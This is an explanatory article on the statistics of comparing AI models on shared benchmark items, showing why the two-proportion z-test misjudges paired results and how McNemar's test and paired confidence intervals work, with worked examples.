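# Does the two-proportion z-test fit AI benchmark comparisons when both models answer the same items?

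## What does the two-proportion z-test compute, and what does it assume?

The two-proportion z-test is a standard way to compare two rates, such as the survival rates of two groups of patients. It divides the difference between the rates by an estimate of how large a difference chance alone would typically produce. Researchers also use it to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models, because the result of a model evaluation is usually a rate, the share of questions the model answered correctly. The test assumes that the two samples are independent, meaning that no observation in one is linked to an observation in the other. Two AI models normally answer the same questions, so this assumption is doubtful for most model comparisons.

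### Benchmarks, pass rates and chance

A benchmark is a fixed set of items, which can be questions, tasks or prompts, with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's pass rate is the share of items it gets right. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, has 14,042 items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists much smaller benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified with 500 software tasks, FrontierMath with around 300 problems, MLE-bench with 75 data-science competitions, and the AIME mathematics contest with 15 problems.

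Developers tend to publish one pass rate per model and treat the model with the higher rate as better. Chandrahas (2026) points out in *evalci* that on a few thousand items, a gap of 2 percentage points is often no larger than chance would produce.

Chance affects a model's pass rate even though the benchmark's items are fixed, because the benchmark could have contained other items. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) notes that one classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) can beat another on a particular random test set even though the two would perform identically on the whole population. Many AI models also answer with some randomness, so the same model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next.

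Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the first kind of chance precise by treating the items as a random draw from an imagined, infinitely large item population of similar items. The goal is then to estimate the model's pass rate over that whole population. Most readers of benchmark scores want to know how a model will do on similar items it has not yet seen. For this reason, Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, treats the test set as a "random factor", which the experimenter samples in order to generalise beyond it, and the choice of model as a fixed factor. A reader who cares only about the items in the benchmark doesn't need to assume an item population, and the only uncertainty left is then the randomness of the answers.

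Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and model A gets 720 right while model B gets 690, a gap of 3 percentage points. Would model A still score higher on a new sample of items?

### Building the test

The test starts from the null hypothesis that A and B have the same pass rate over the whole item population. It then calculates how large a gap chance would produce if that were true.

Take one random item and score it 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. Let p be the model's true pass rate. The score has mean p. Its squared distance from that mean is (1 − p)² with probability p, and p² with probability 1 − p, which averages out to p(1 − p). This is the variance of one score. With n independent items the variances add up to np(1 − p), and turning the total into a rate means dividing by n, which divides the variance by n²:

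Variance of a pass rate = p(1 − p)/n

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. We don't know the true p, so we use the observed pass rate instead. Model A's standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/1,000), or 1.42 points, and model B's is 1.46 points.

The formula accounts for both the differences among items and the randomness of the model's answers. Miller gives an example where a model's probability of passing an item is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across the item population. The differences among items contribute 1/12 to the variance of a score, and the randomness of the answers contributes 1/6. These add up to 1/4, which equals p(1 − p) for a pass rate of one half.

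Next comes the difference between the two rates. If the samples are independent, the variances add, even though the rates are subtracted. A lucky draw for B narrows the gap and an unlucky one widens it, so B's chance error is extra noise on top of A's. With p₁ and n₁ for the first model's pass rate and number of items, and p₂ and n₂ for the second's:

Unpooled standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

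For the example this is 2.04 points. It is "unpooled" because each model keeps its own rate. Under the null hypothesis, however, the two models share one true rate, and the best estimate of it combines both sets of results: (720 + 690)/2,000 = 0.705. Putting this pooled rate, p̄, in both places gives the version that the test uses:

Pooled standard error = √[p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

z = (p₁ − p₂)/pooled standard error

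| | Items right | Items wrong | Pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 720 | 280 | 72.0% | 1.42 points |
| Model B | 690 | 310 | 69.0% | 1.46 points |
| Difference, pooled | | | 3.0 points | 2.04 points |

So z is 3.0/2.04, or 1.47: the observed gap is about one and a half times the typical chance gap.

Textbooks use the pooled standard error for the test and the unpooled one for confidence intervals, because an interval does not assume that the rates are equal. Penn State's *Normal Approximation Method Formulas* notes that many statistical programs, including Minitab, use the unpooled version by default, even for the test. With equal sample sizes, the choice rarely matters. The two variances then differ by (p₁ − p₂)²/(2n), which in the example changes the standard error by about a thousandth of a point.

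### From z to a conclusion

In large samples, if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions hold, z follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under those conditions, the probability of a z value at least as far from zero as 1.47, in either direction, is about 0.14. This probability is the p-value. By convention, a result is significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, which means a z value beyond 1.96 in either direction. A's lead of 30 items is therefore not significant. At these pass rates, A would need a lead of about 40 items, or 4 points.

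A p-value of 0.14 does not show that the models are equally good, or that the null hypothesis has a 14% chance of being true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) put the second misreading first in their list of 25 in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also be the probability of that hypothesis. More importantly for benchmarks, they also point out that a p-value tests all the assumptions of the calculation at once. A small p-value may come from a real difference or a broken assumption, and a broken assumption can also produce a large one. If the two samples are not independent, 0.14 may be the wrong p-value.

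A confidence interval gives more information than the test's verdict. It is a range of values for the true difference, built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. It is usually calculated as the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 unpooled standard errors, which here gives −1.0 to 7.0 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from B being slightly better to A being better by a wide margin. Apart from the small mismatch between the two standard errors, the test is significant exactly when the interval excludes zero. Bowyer and colleagues stress that the interval and the test share the same weaknesses because they are built from the same components.

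A test's Type I error rate is how often, over many uses, it finds a difference when there is none. With a cut-off of 0.05, this rate should be 5%. A test is conservative if its true rate is lower than the stated one. Power is how often a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists, and a conservative test has lower power.

The 5% false-positive rate applies to a single comparison, but leaderboards usually involve many. Chandrahas compared every pair of nine models, 36 pairs in all, using their published MMLU scores as if the samples were independent, and corrected for the number of comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. One was the 0.8-point lead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 89.9%, over GPT-4o. Tested on its own, that lead gives a z value of about 2.2, which passes the usual cut-off.

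### When the normal approximation is good enough

A count of passes is a whole number between 0 and n, so the bell curve only approximates its distribution. To use this approximation, Penn State requires at least 10 successes and 10 failures in each group, while OpenStax's *Comparing Two Independent Population Proportions* requires five of each. Every count in the running example is at least 280, so it meets both rules. A 15-problem contest cannot meet the stricter rule, which needs at least 20 items. Larger benchmarks can also fail it when models get nearly everything right. A pass rate of 97% on 300 items, for example, leaves only nine failures.

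Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual confidence interval on small samples. They simulated benchmarks with known true pass rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and counted how often the interval contained the true value. With 100 items, 95% intervals for a single model contained it 92.5% of the time. Intervals for the difference between two independent models also fell well short of 95% when there were few items. If a model passes every item, its estimated standard error is zero, as if its true pass rate were certain to be 100%.

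For small benchmarks they recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the results with a starting assumption about the pass rate (in their case, that all values are equally likely). Fisher's exact test, an alternative for independent samples, avoids the normal approximation but is overly conservative, especially with few items. They decline to name a sample size at which the usual formula becomes safe, and the rules of ten and five are best treated as rough guides. The approximation is good enough for two models near 70% on 1,000 items, but adding items does not make dependent samples independent.

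### Two assumptions of independence

The test suits studies in which each observation belongs to only one group. Runestone Academy's *Difference of two proportions* teaches it with a trial in which 40 patients who had received CPR for a heart attack got a blood thinner and 50 others did not. In another example, a poll gave 771 people two statements about a health-care law in one order and gave 732 others the same statements in reverse order. Approval was 47% in the first group and 34% in the second, for a z value above 5. Web companies run the same kind of experiment when they show two versions of a page to different visitors and compare how many click. Random assignment determines who is in each group, and one person's outcome doesn't affect another's.

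Runestone Academy says the test requires observations to be independent "both within and between groups". These are separate assumptions, and they affect different parts of the formula.

Independence within a sample is what makes the variance of one pass rate equal to p(1 − p)/n. In general, the variance of a total is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every pair of observations. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and it is zero when they are independent. The full expression for one model is:

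Variance of a pass rate = p(1 − p)/n + (1/n²) × the sum of the covariances between its scores on different items

The short formula drops the second term. If items are related, for instance because several concern the same passage, that term is usually positive, so the short formula underestimates the standard error.

Independence between the samples comes in one step later, when the two variances are added:

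Variance of the difference = variance of p₁ + variance of p₂ − 2 × the covariance of p₁ and p₂

The test omits the covariance term, which is zero for two separate groups of patients. When two models answer the same items, the covariance is usually positive because an item that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Omitting a positive covariance makes the test's standard error too large.

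Either assumption can hold without the other. When two models answer the same 1,000 unrelated items, the results are independent within each sample but not between samples. The reverse is true when each model gets its own random set of text passages, with several questions on each. In medicine, the study design often makes the samples independent because, as Williams observes, a patient can usefully receive only drug A or drug B, whereas every model can take the same test cases. Introductory teaching may help explain why people still use the test when models answer the same items. eCampusOntario's *Statistical Inference for Two Population Proportions* tells students that independent samples are the only way to compare two proportions, which is wrong, since McNemar's test has been available for paired data since 1947.

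Sarvari and Al-fagih's *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (2025) has both problems. They gave models the records of the same 1,000 hospital admissions, with about 14,400 recorded diagnoses, and used a pooled z-test to compare the shares of diagnoses that the models found. The samples were linked because each model saw the same patients. The diagnoses were also grouped, around 14 to an admission, so one confusing record could make a model miss several. The leading model, Gemini 2.5, found 97.4% of the diagnoses that counted, with a 95% interval of 97.0% to 97.8%. By the short formula, an interval that narrow requires several thousand independent observations; 1,000 would give about 1 percentage point on either side. The shared patients probably made the test's standard error too large and the grouped diagnoses probably made it too small, but we can't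 tell from the published rates alone which error was bigger.

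## What goes wrong when both models answer the same items?

When two models answer the same items, the z-test's standard error is usually too large, so the test misses real differences between them. How far off it is depends on how often both models pass the same items, which can't be calculated from their pass rates alone.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the idea with exams. If model A scores 50% on this year's exam and model B scores 60% on last year's, B may have had the easier exam. If both take the same exam, easy questions raise both scores and can't explain the gap, so the same 10 points are stronger evidence that B is better.

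### The missing covariance

Let a be the chance error in A's pass rate, meaning the observed rate minus the true rate over the item population, and let b be the same for B. The chance error in the gap between them is a − b, and its square is:

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

Now average each term over many imagined draws of items. The average of a² is the variance of A's pass rate, the average of b² is the variance of B's, and the average of ab is the covariance of the two. Therefore:

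Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

When the models share items, a draw with many easy items tends to make a and b both positive, and a draw with many hard items tends to make them both negative, so ab tends to be positive. Subtracting one pass rate from the other cancels the part of the error that the models share. The last term accounts for this cancellation, but the z-test omits it.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, compare the problem to medical studies that measure the same patients before and after a treatment. They also describe how easily users of the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, can make the mistake. The program reports a standard error for each model on each task, and anyone who combines two of these as if they were independent will overestimate the standard error of the difference.

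The covariance is simple to calculate when every score is 1 or 0. The product of the two models' scores on an item is 1 only if both are right, so its average is the share of items that both get right. Subtracting the product of the two means gives the covariance for one item:

Cov(A, B) = share both right − p₁p₂

In the running example, if the two models' results were unrelated, both models would be right on 0.72 × 0.69 = 49.7% of the items, or about 497. The covariance is positive if the overlap is larger than this and negative if it is smaller. The covariance of the two pass rates is the one-item covariance divided by n, because A's score on one item has no link to B's score on a different item when the items are unrelated.

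Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the models, ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. Miller uses it to write the correct standard error in terms of the two that developers may already report:

Standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

With standard errors of 1.42 and 1.46 points and ρ = 0.5, accounting for the correlation gives a standard error of about 1.45 points for the difference, compared with 2.04 from the z-test. When the two standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. Miller's example with ρ = 0.5 gives a reduction of one third, but this is an arithmetic error. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so the variance of the difference falls from 1/6 to 1/12.

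Miller also shows that all the covariance comes from the items, because the randomness in one model's answers is unrelated to the randomness in the other's.

### Three tables with the same totals

A 2×2 table of joint outcomes shows what the pass rates leave out. It sorts the items by whether each model was right. Here is one possible table for the running example:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
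|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 600 | 120 | 720 |
| A wrong | 90 | 190 | 280 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

A leaderboard shows only the totals. A alone answered 120 items correctly, and B alone answered 90 correctly. These are the discordant items, and A's lead of 30 is the difference between the two counts.

The discordant items also determine the standard error. On each item, A's score minus B's is 1, −1 or 0, and its square is 1 on discordant items and 0 on all others. If the models have equal true pass rates, the average difference is zero, so the variance of the difference on one item is the share of discordant items. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the number of discordant items, divided by n. Here the standard error is √210/1,000, or 1.45 points, and z is 30/√210 = 2.07. McNemar's test uses this z value.

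Other tables have the same totals:

| Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right | ρ | Standard error | Paired z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 120 | 90 | 190 | 0.50 | 1.45 points | 2.07 | 0.04 |
| 497 | 223 | 193 | 87 | 0.00 | 2.04 points | 1.47 | 0.14 |
| 430 | 290 | 260 | 20 | −0.32 | 2.35 points | 1.28 | 0.20 |

The two-proportion z-test gives 1.47 in every row because it uses only the totals. This is correct when the models share 497 passes, the number expected if their results were independent. With 600 shared passes, A's lead is significant at the usual level, but the z-test fails to detect it. With 430 shared passes, the evidence for A is weaker than the z-test indicates.

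The totals allow even more extreme cases, since the number of items that both models pass could be anywhere from 410 to 690. At 690, A passes everything that B passes plus 30 more items, and the paired z is 5.5. At 410, it is 1.24. From the scores of 72% and 69% alone, a reader therefore can't tell whether the evidence that A is better is overwhelming or A's lead could easily be due to chance.

### False positives and missed differences

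To find the test's Type I error rate, suppose that both models have the same true pass rate p. The z-test takes the variance of the gap to be 2p(1 − p)/n, but its true variance is:

2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/n

The test's z values therefore have a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ), not the 1 of a standard normal distribution. This means a cutoff of 1.96 corresponds to a gap of 1.96/√(1 − ρ) true standard errors. At ρ = 0.5 this is 2.77, and chance produces a gap that large only about 0.6% of the time, compared with the test's stated false-positive rate of 5%.

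The z-test produces fewer false positives, but it also has less power to detect real differences. A real difference that a correct test would detect 80% of the time is 2.80 true standard errors wide: 1.96 to reach the cut-off, plus 0.84 so that four out of five samples land beyond it. The z-test's cut-off is 2.77 true standard errors, almost exactly where the typical sample falls, so it detects the same difference only about 51% of the time.

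| ρ | z-test's standard error ÷ true one | Type I error rate | Power when a correct test has 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.32 | 0.87 | 8.8% | 86% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.0% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.6% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 0.001% | 6% |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang finds that on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the variance of one model's scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

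The bottom row matches a case that Kübler and colleagues describe. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for instance by storing its numbers at lower precision, and then check whether its accuracy has dropped. The original and compressed versions behave very similarly; in the example, both pass about half of the items and they disagree on about 10%. The true variance of the gap is then a fifth of what the independence formula gives, so the formula's standard error is about 2.2 times too large. A developer who used the z-test would miss nearly all the losses that a correct test usually catches, and might conclude that compression had done no harm.

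When the two models' results are positively correlated, the z-test understates the significance of the difference between them. The paired z is further from zero than the independent one, so a difference that is significant on the z-test will also be significant on a paired test. A difference that is not significant on the z-test may still be significant on a paired test. Item-by-item results might therefore separate some of the neighbouring models on the MMLU leaderboard that Chandrahas could not separate using published scores.

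### When could the correlation be negative?

The z-test is conservative for paired data only if the correlation is zero or positive, though statisticians often omit this condition. If the correlation is negative, the models' errors tend to go in opposite directions, so subtracting one pass rate from the other adds the errors together. The z-test's standard error is then too small. At ρ = −0.32, a test with a stated false positive rate of 5% gives false positives almost 9% of the time. Its power also rises, to 86% in the table, but only because the test reports differences too readily.

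Negative correlation can raise the false-positive rate to at most about 17%, which happens when the correlation ρ is −1 and the true variance is twice the assumed one. High pass rates lower this maximum, because two models that each pass most items must pass some of the same ones. If both have a true pass rate p of at least one half, they must both pass at least a fraction 2p − 1 of the items, so ρ can't be lower than −(1 − p)/p. At a pass rate of 70%, the lowest possible ρ is −0.43, which gives a false-positive rate of about 10%. At 90%, it is −0.11 and the rate is about 6%, so negative correlation has little effect when both models pass nearly every item.

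How developers choose items could make the correlation negative. Suppose they make a benchmark harder by removing every item that both models pass. In the table with 600 shared passes, this leaves 400 items: 120 that only A gets right, 90 that only B gets right and 190 that neither does. The correlation drops from 0.5 to −0.35, although neither model has changed. The paired z is still 2.07, because the discordant items are the same. The independent z rises from 1.47 to 2.41, so the z-test now overstates the evidence instead of understating it.

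Kübler and colleagues recommend a form of this pruning. They show that items on which two models agree do not help a paired test detect a difference, so they advise removing items that are unlikely to produce a disagreement. This let them cut MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by almost half while keeping most of the items on which models disagreed. Pruning saves money and does not harm a paired analysis, but it lowers the correlation between the two models' scores and so changes the result of a test that treats those scores as independent.

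If the developers keep only items that B got wrong, the selection itself lowers B's score, and no standard error can make the comparison fair. They could balance the selection by combining items that A failed with an equal number that B failed. Each model would then be weak on the half it had failed. Suppose that on new runs each model passes 30% of that half and 70% of the other, and that their results are otherwise independent. Both have an overall pass rate of 50%, ρ is −0.16, and the z-test's false-positive rate is about 7%. In practice, some items within each half would be harder than others for both models, which would push the correlation back up. A benchmark that mixes two subjects could also produce a negative correlation if each model specialised in one of them.

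On ordinary benchmarks, two models' scores on the same items are probably positively correlated. Miller expects this even between unrelated models. Wang shows that language models with similar overall accuracy also tend to do similarly on individual questions, and suggests this may be because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. A strongly negative correlation would require models with opposite strengths, or items selected in a way that made their strengths look opposite.

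### Dietterich's warning about false positives

In the best-known warning against this use of the z-test, Dietterich concluded in 1998 that the test has a high probability of Type I error in certain situations and "should never be used". This seems to contradict the point that the test is normally conservative, which should mean too few false positives. The results differ because the simulation behind the warning gave the two competitors opposite strengths.

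Dietterich designed a simulation as a worst case, with two imaginary learning algorithms, A and B, that had the same overall error rate, ε. On half of the population, A's error rate was ε/2 and B's was 3ε/2. On the other half, the rates were reversed. If ε was 10%, for example, each algorithm was wrong on 5% of one half and 15% of the other. One algorithm had an advantage unless the random test set contained equal numbers from the two halves. The z-test gave more than 5% false positives, while McNemar's test did not.

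The covariance formula accounts for this. On every item, the product of the two error rates is ¾ε². If the errors were unrelated across the whole population, both algorithms would be wrong on a share ε² of the items. The covariance is therefore −ε²/4, and dividing by the variance ε(1 − ε) gives:

ρ = −ε/[4(1 − ε)]

At an error rate of 10%, ρ is −0.03 and the expected false-positive rate is 5.3%. At 40%, ρ is −0.17 and the expected rate is 7.0%. A later paper, *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (2023), repeated the simulation with an error rate of 10% and measured 5.6%. The negative correlation causes the excess false positives, and the excess is modest even though the design was meant as a worst case.

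In Dietterich's experiments with real algorithms, unlike in the simulation, the z-test had an acceptable false-positive rate, but its power was low, as one would expect with a positive correlation. The experiments compared C4.5, which builds decision trees, with a nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new case the class of the most similar known case. To make the null hypothesis true, Dietterich weakened the better algorithm on each of three data sets until the two had equal average accuracy. Dietterich suspected that the pattern in the simulation doesn't arise in practice because most algorithms make their errors in the same place, near the boundaries between classes.

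The 2023 paper also measured false-positive rates on four other data sets, two artificial and two real:

| Data set | z-test | McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat of Dietterich's simulation | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| EXP6 (artificial, six classes) | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Simple (artificial, two classes) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Letter recognition | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.0% | 6.0% |

The z-test's false positive rate was well below 5% on three of these four. The MNIST figures come from only 100 trials, so 2.0% means two false positives and 6.0% means six. The exception is letter recognition, where the rate was close to 5% and the correlation between models may not be the only influence.

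Another influence is that these experiments compare learning algorithms, whereas the usual question is about two finished AI models. Dietterich distinguishes a classifier, which is a finished product, from a learning algorithm, which produces a new classifier from each set of training data. The experiments concern which of two algorithms would produce more accurate classifiers on average, over many possible training sets. Two algorithms can tie on that average even when the classifiers they produce from one training set truly differ in accuracy. If a test correctly detects that difference, the experiment still counts it as a false positive. McNemar's test and the z-test both have this weakness because they use only one trained classifier from each algorithm.

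This extra source of chance raises false-positive rates in the experiments with real training, while positive correlation lowers the z-test's rate. The extra chance played no part in the simulation, where Dietterich trained no classifiers and drew errors at the chosen rates. The different question can't explain the false positives there, but it does explain why Dietterich recommended a more elaborate procedure for algorithms that take little compute to run. The procedure splits the data in half five times, trains each algorithm on each half and tests it on the other.

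Someone choosing between two released AI models is comparing finished products, so random variation between training runs doesn't matter. Dietterich recommends McNemar's test for comparing two finished classifiers on a separate test set. A developer who wants to know whether one training method is better than another is comparing algorithms, and needs several training runs of each as well as enough items.

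Dietterich found that the false-positive problem seen in simulations did not appear on realistic data, but still concluded that "there can be no justification for ever employing" the uncorrected z-test, because it falsely assumes independence and McNemar's test performs better.

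## How do McNemar's test and other paired tests work?

McNemar's test compares two models using only the discordant items, which one model got right and the other got wrong. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published it in 1947 for comparing two rates measured on the same people. Several other tests also use item-by-item results. On a large benchmark with right-or-wrong scoring, all these tests nearly always agree, but the choice between them matters more when the benchmark is small or the scores are graded.

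### Every disagreement is a coin toss

In the running example, A alone gets b = 120 items right and B alone gets c = 90. Items that both models get right count toward both pass rates, so the two rates are equal exactly when items that only A gets right are as common as items that only B gets right. Under the null hypothesis of equal pass rates, each discordant item is therefore equally likely to favor A or B, like the toss of a fair coin.

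The example has 210 tosses, so chance alone would give about 105 heads. The number of heads in m fair tosses has a variance of m/4, which makes the standard deviation √210/2, or 7.25. A's 120 heads are 15 more than expected, or 2.07 standard deviations. In symbols:

z = [b − (b + c)/2] / [√(b + c)/2] = (b − c)/√(b + c)

McNemar's statistic is the square of this:

(b − c)²/(b + c) = 30²/210 = 4.29

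Squaring removes the sign, so a lead for either model counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. The square of a standard normal value follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a 5% cut-off of 1.96², or 3.84. A's lead is significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.038, whereas the independent-samples test gave 0.14 for the same pass rates.

The calculation treats the number of discordant items as fixed, although another sample of items might have produced 190 or 230 of them. The test is still valid because, under the null hypothesis, each model is equally likely to be the one that answered a discordant item correctly, however many such items there are.

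### Why the other 790 items don't affect the p-value

The 790 items on which the models agree can be ignored because both models get the same score on each of them, whichever model is better, so these items are no evidence for either. This is why Kübler and colleagues could recommend pruning. With all 1,000 items, A's lead is 3.0 points and its standard error is 1.45 points. With only the 210 discordant items, the lead grows to 14.3 points and the standard error to 6.9 points, so the ratio of lead to standard error is 2.07 in both cases.

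The agreeing items do affect the size of the gap. On a benchmark of 10,000 items, a split of 120 to 90 would give the same p-value, but A's lead would be only 0.3 points. Someone choosing between the models might pay more for a 3-point improvement but ignore one of 0.3 points, so the gap in points should be reported with the p-value.

### Four versions of the p-value

The number of heads is a whole number, while the bell curve is continuous. Statisticians have dealt with this mismatch in four ways.

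The chi-square version, used above, approximates the binomial distribution with a bell curve. The exact version uses the binomial distribution itself, which gives the true probability of each possible number of heads. The probability of 90 or fewer heads in 210 fair tosses is 0.0226, and doubling this to cover a lead for either model gives a p-value of 0.045.

The mid-p version works like the exact one but counts only half the probability of the observed split. The probability of exactly 90 heads is 0.0065, so subtracting half of that from each tail lowers the p-value from 0.045 to 0.039.

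The continuity-corrected version approximates the exact p-value by subtracting 1 from the lead before squaring it. The statistic is then 29²/210 = 4.00, and the p-value is again 0.045.

A's lead is significant under all four versions, but the choice of version can change whether a lead is significant. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared two open models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense with 10,042 items. Gemma alone was right on 295 items and Llama alone on 249, which gives Gemma a lead of 0.46 percentage points. The p-value is 0.049 with the chi-square version and 0.054 with the exact version. Kotawala also checked six other close pairs, and none of their gaps was significant under any version.

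The differences are larger in small samples. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) uses a study of 21 children tested for an airway problem before and after a stem cell transplant. After the transplant, seven had developed the problem and one no longer had it.

| Version | 120 to 90 (running example) | 295 to 249 (HellaSwag) | 7 to 1 (children) |
|---|---|---|---|
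| Chi-square | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.034 |
| Mid-p | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.039 |
| Exact | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.077 |

The children's data show why the exact version is conservative. In eight fair tosses, a split of 7 to 1 or more extreme has a probability of 7.0%, which is too high to be significant at the 5% level. Only a split of 8 to 0 is significant, and its probability is 0.8%, so the exact test's Type I error rate with eight discordant pairs is 0.8%. With five or fewer discordant pairs, the test can never reach significance, because even a split of 5 to 0 has a p-value of 0.06.

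Under the mid-p version, a split of 7 to 1 is significant, so the error rate with exactly eight discordant pairs is 7.0%. The rate is well below 5% for some other numbers of pairs, such as seven (1.6%) and ten (2.1%). Since the number of discordant pairs varies from sample to sample, the high and low rates tend to average out.

### Which version to use

Fagerland and colleagues tested how well the averaging works by calculating true error rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rate and strength of association, with 10 to 100 pairs in each sample. The chi-square version's error rate exceeded the stated 5% in 29% of these cases, though never by much, while the mid-p version's never exceeded it. The averages below are lower than a typical study would see because the calculation heavily weighted success rates near 0 and 100%.

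Kotawala tested the same versions on simulated benchmarks of 500 items, with 1,500 trials for each setting. In each setting, a test should detect the true gap 80% of the time, according to the standard formula.

| Version | Average Type I error rate, 10–100 pairs | Highest Type I error rate, 10–100 pairs | Median power, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 4.3% | 5.37% | 79% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 79% |
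| Exact | 2.0% | 3.67% | 76% |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.57% | 76% |

At 500 items, every version's Type I error rate was within 1.1 percentage points of 5%, so the choice of version had little effect on false positives. The exact and continuity-corrected versions still had about 3 points less power.

Mid-p is a good default for benchmarks of any size, and the chi-square version is just as good when there are many discordant items. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact version. That seems too strong, because some users need a guarantee that the error rate never exceeds 5%, which only an exact test provides. The continuity correction has little use now that computers can calculate the exact p-value.

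Another exact test uses the agreeing items as well as the disagreeing ones. It considers every table possible with the same total number of items, including tables with more or fewer disagreements. This makes it less conservative than the exact McNemar's test, so the p-value for the children falls from 0.070 to 0.035. However, it needs much more computation, and Fagerland and colleagues found that mid-p performs almost as well.

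An evaluator should choose the version of McNemar's test before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could easily pick the chi-square version for a pair like the one on HellaSwag and report a significant difference, even though p-values of 0.049 and 0.054 are practically the same evidence for Gemma's lead.

### A z-test on the differences

McNemar's test gives a p-value but no range of plausible values for the gap. A z-test on the item-level differences (A's score minus B's) gives both. The average of these differences is A's lead:

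Average difference = (b − c)/n = 30/1,000 = 0.030

The variance of the differences is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

Variance = (b + c)/n − [(b − c)/n]² = 0.210 − 0.0009 = 0.2091

Dividing by n and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.45 points. The z value is then 2.07 and the p-value 0.038, the same as in McNemar's test to the digits shown. The only difference between the tests is the small term 0.0009. McNemar's test leaves it out because the average difference is zero under the null hypothesis. If X is McNemar's statistic, the square of the paired z is:

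z² = X/(1 − X/n)

With 1,000 items, the paired z-test and McNemar's test give almost identical results. For the 21 children, the paired z-test gives a p-value of 0.017, while McNemar's test gives 0.034, so McNemar's test is the safer choice for small samples.

The 95% confidence interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

| | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
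|---|---|---|
| Treating the samples as independent | 2.04 points | −1.0 to 7.0 points |
| Using the item-level differences | 1.45 points | 0.2 to 5.8 points |

The paired interval is about 30% narrower and excludes zero. It still allows for anything from a trivial advantage to a large one.

Miller calculates the same standard error from the correlation between the models, and recommends using the paired version "wherever practicable". Miller also suggests that developers publish a table with the gap, its standard error, the confidence interval and the correlation for each pair of models. Publishing the correlation lets readers check the paired standard error without seeing the individual results.

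### A better interval for small benchmarks

The usual paired interval is unreliable when there are few items. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, found that it contains the true difference at the wrong rate and can include impossible values. If two models agree on all 30 items of a benchmark, the interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the models are certain to be equally good.

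Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, proposed a simple correction to the Wald interval and found that it performs as well as the best available methods. According to PSIAIMS's *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, the correction is to add 1 to each of the two discordant counts and 2 to the number of items, then calculate the interval as usual.

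For the 30-item benchmark, the adjustment adds one imaginary win for each model, making 32 items in total. The interval becomes −8.7 to 8.7 points, which is more believable for 30 items. For the 21 children, the usual interval for the increase is 5 to 52 points, and the adjusted one is 1 to 51 points. The adjustment makes no visible difference in the running example, so there is little reason to ever leave it out.

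### Testing only for a loss

Developers who compress a model usually want to know whether it got worse. To test this, Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact version of McNemar's test. Let b be the number of items that only the original model gets right, and c the number that only the compressed model gets right. The p-value is the probability of b or more heads in b + c fair coin tosses.

If A were the original model in the running example and B the compressed one, the one-sided p-value would be 0.023, half the two-sided value. The one-sided test is more sensitive to a loss but cannot detect an improvement. It is valid only if the developer decides to look for a loss before seeing the results. Choosing the direction after seeing which model is ahead doubles the false-positive rate.

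Kübler and colleagues ran the test on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. Two of their results show why the direction of the changes matters more than the number of changes:

| What the developers stored in 8-bit numbers | Items lost | Items gained | Share of items that changed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
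| The model's working memory (its key-value cache) | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |

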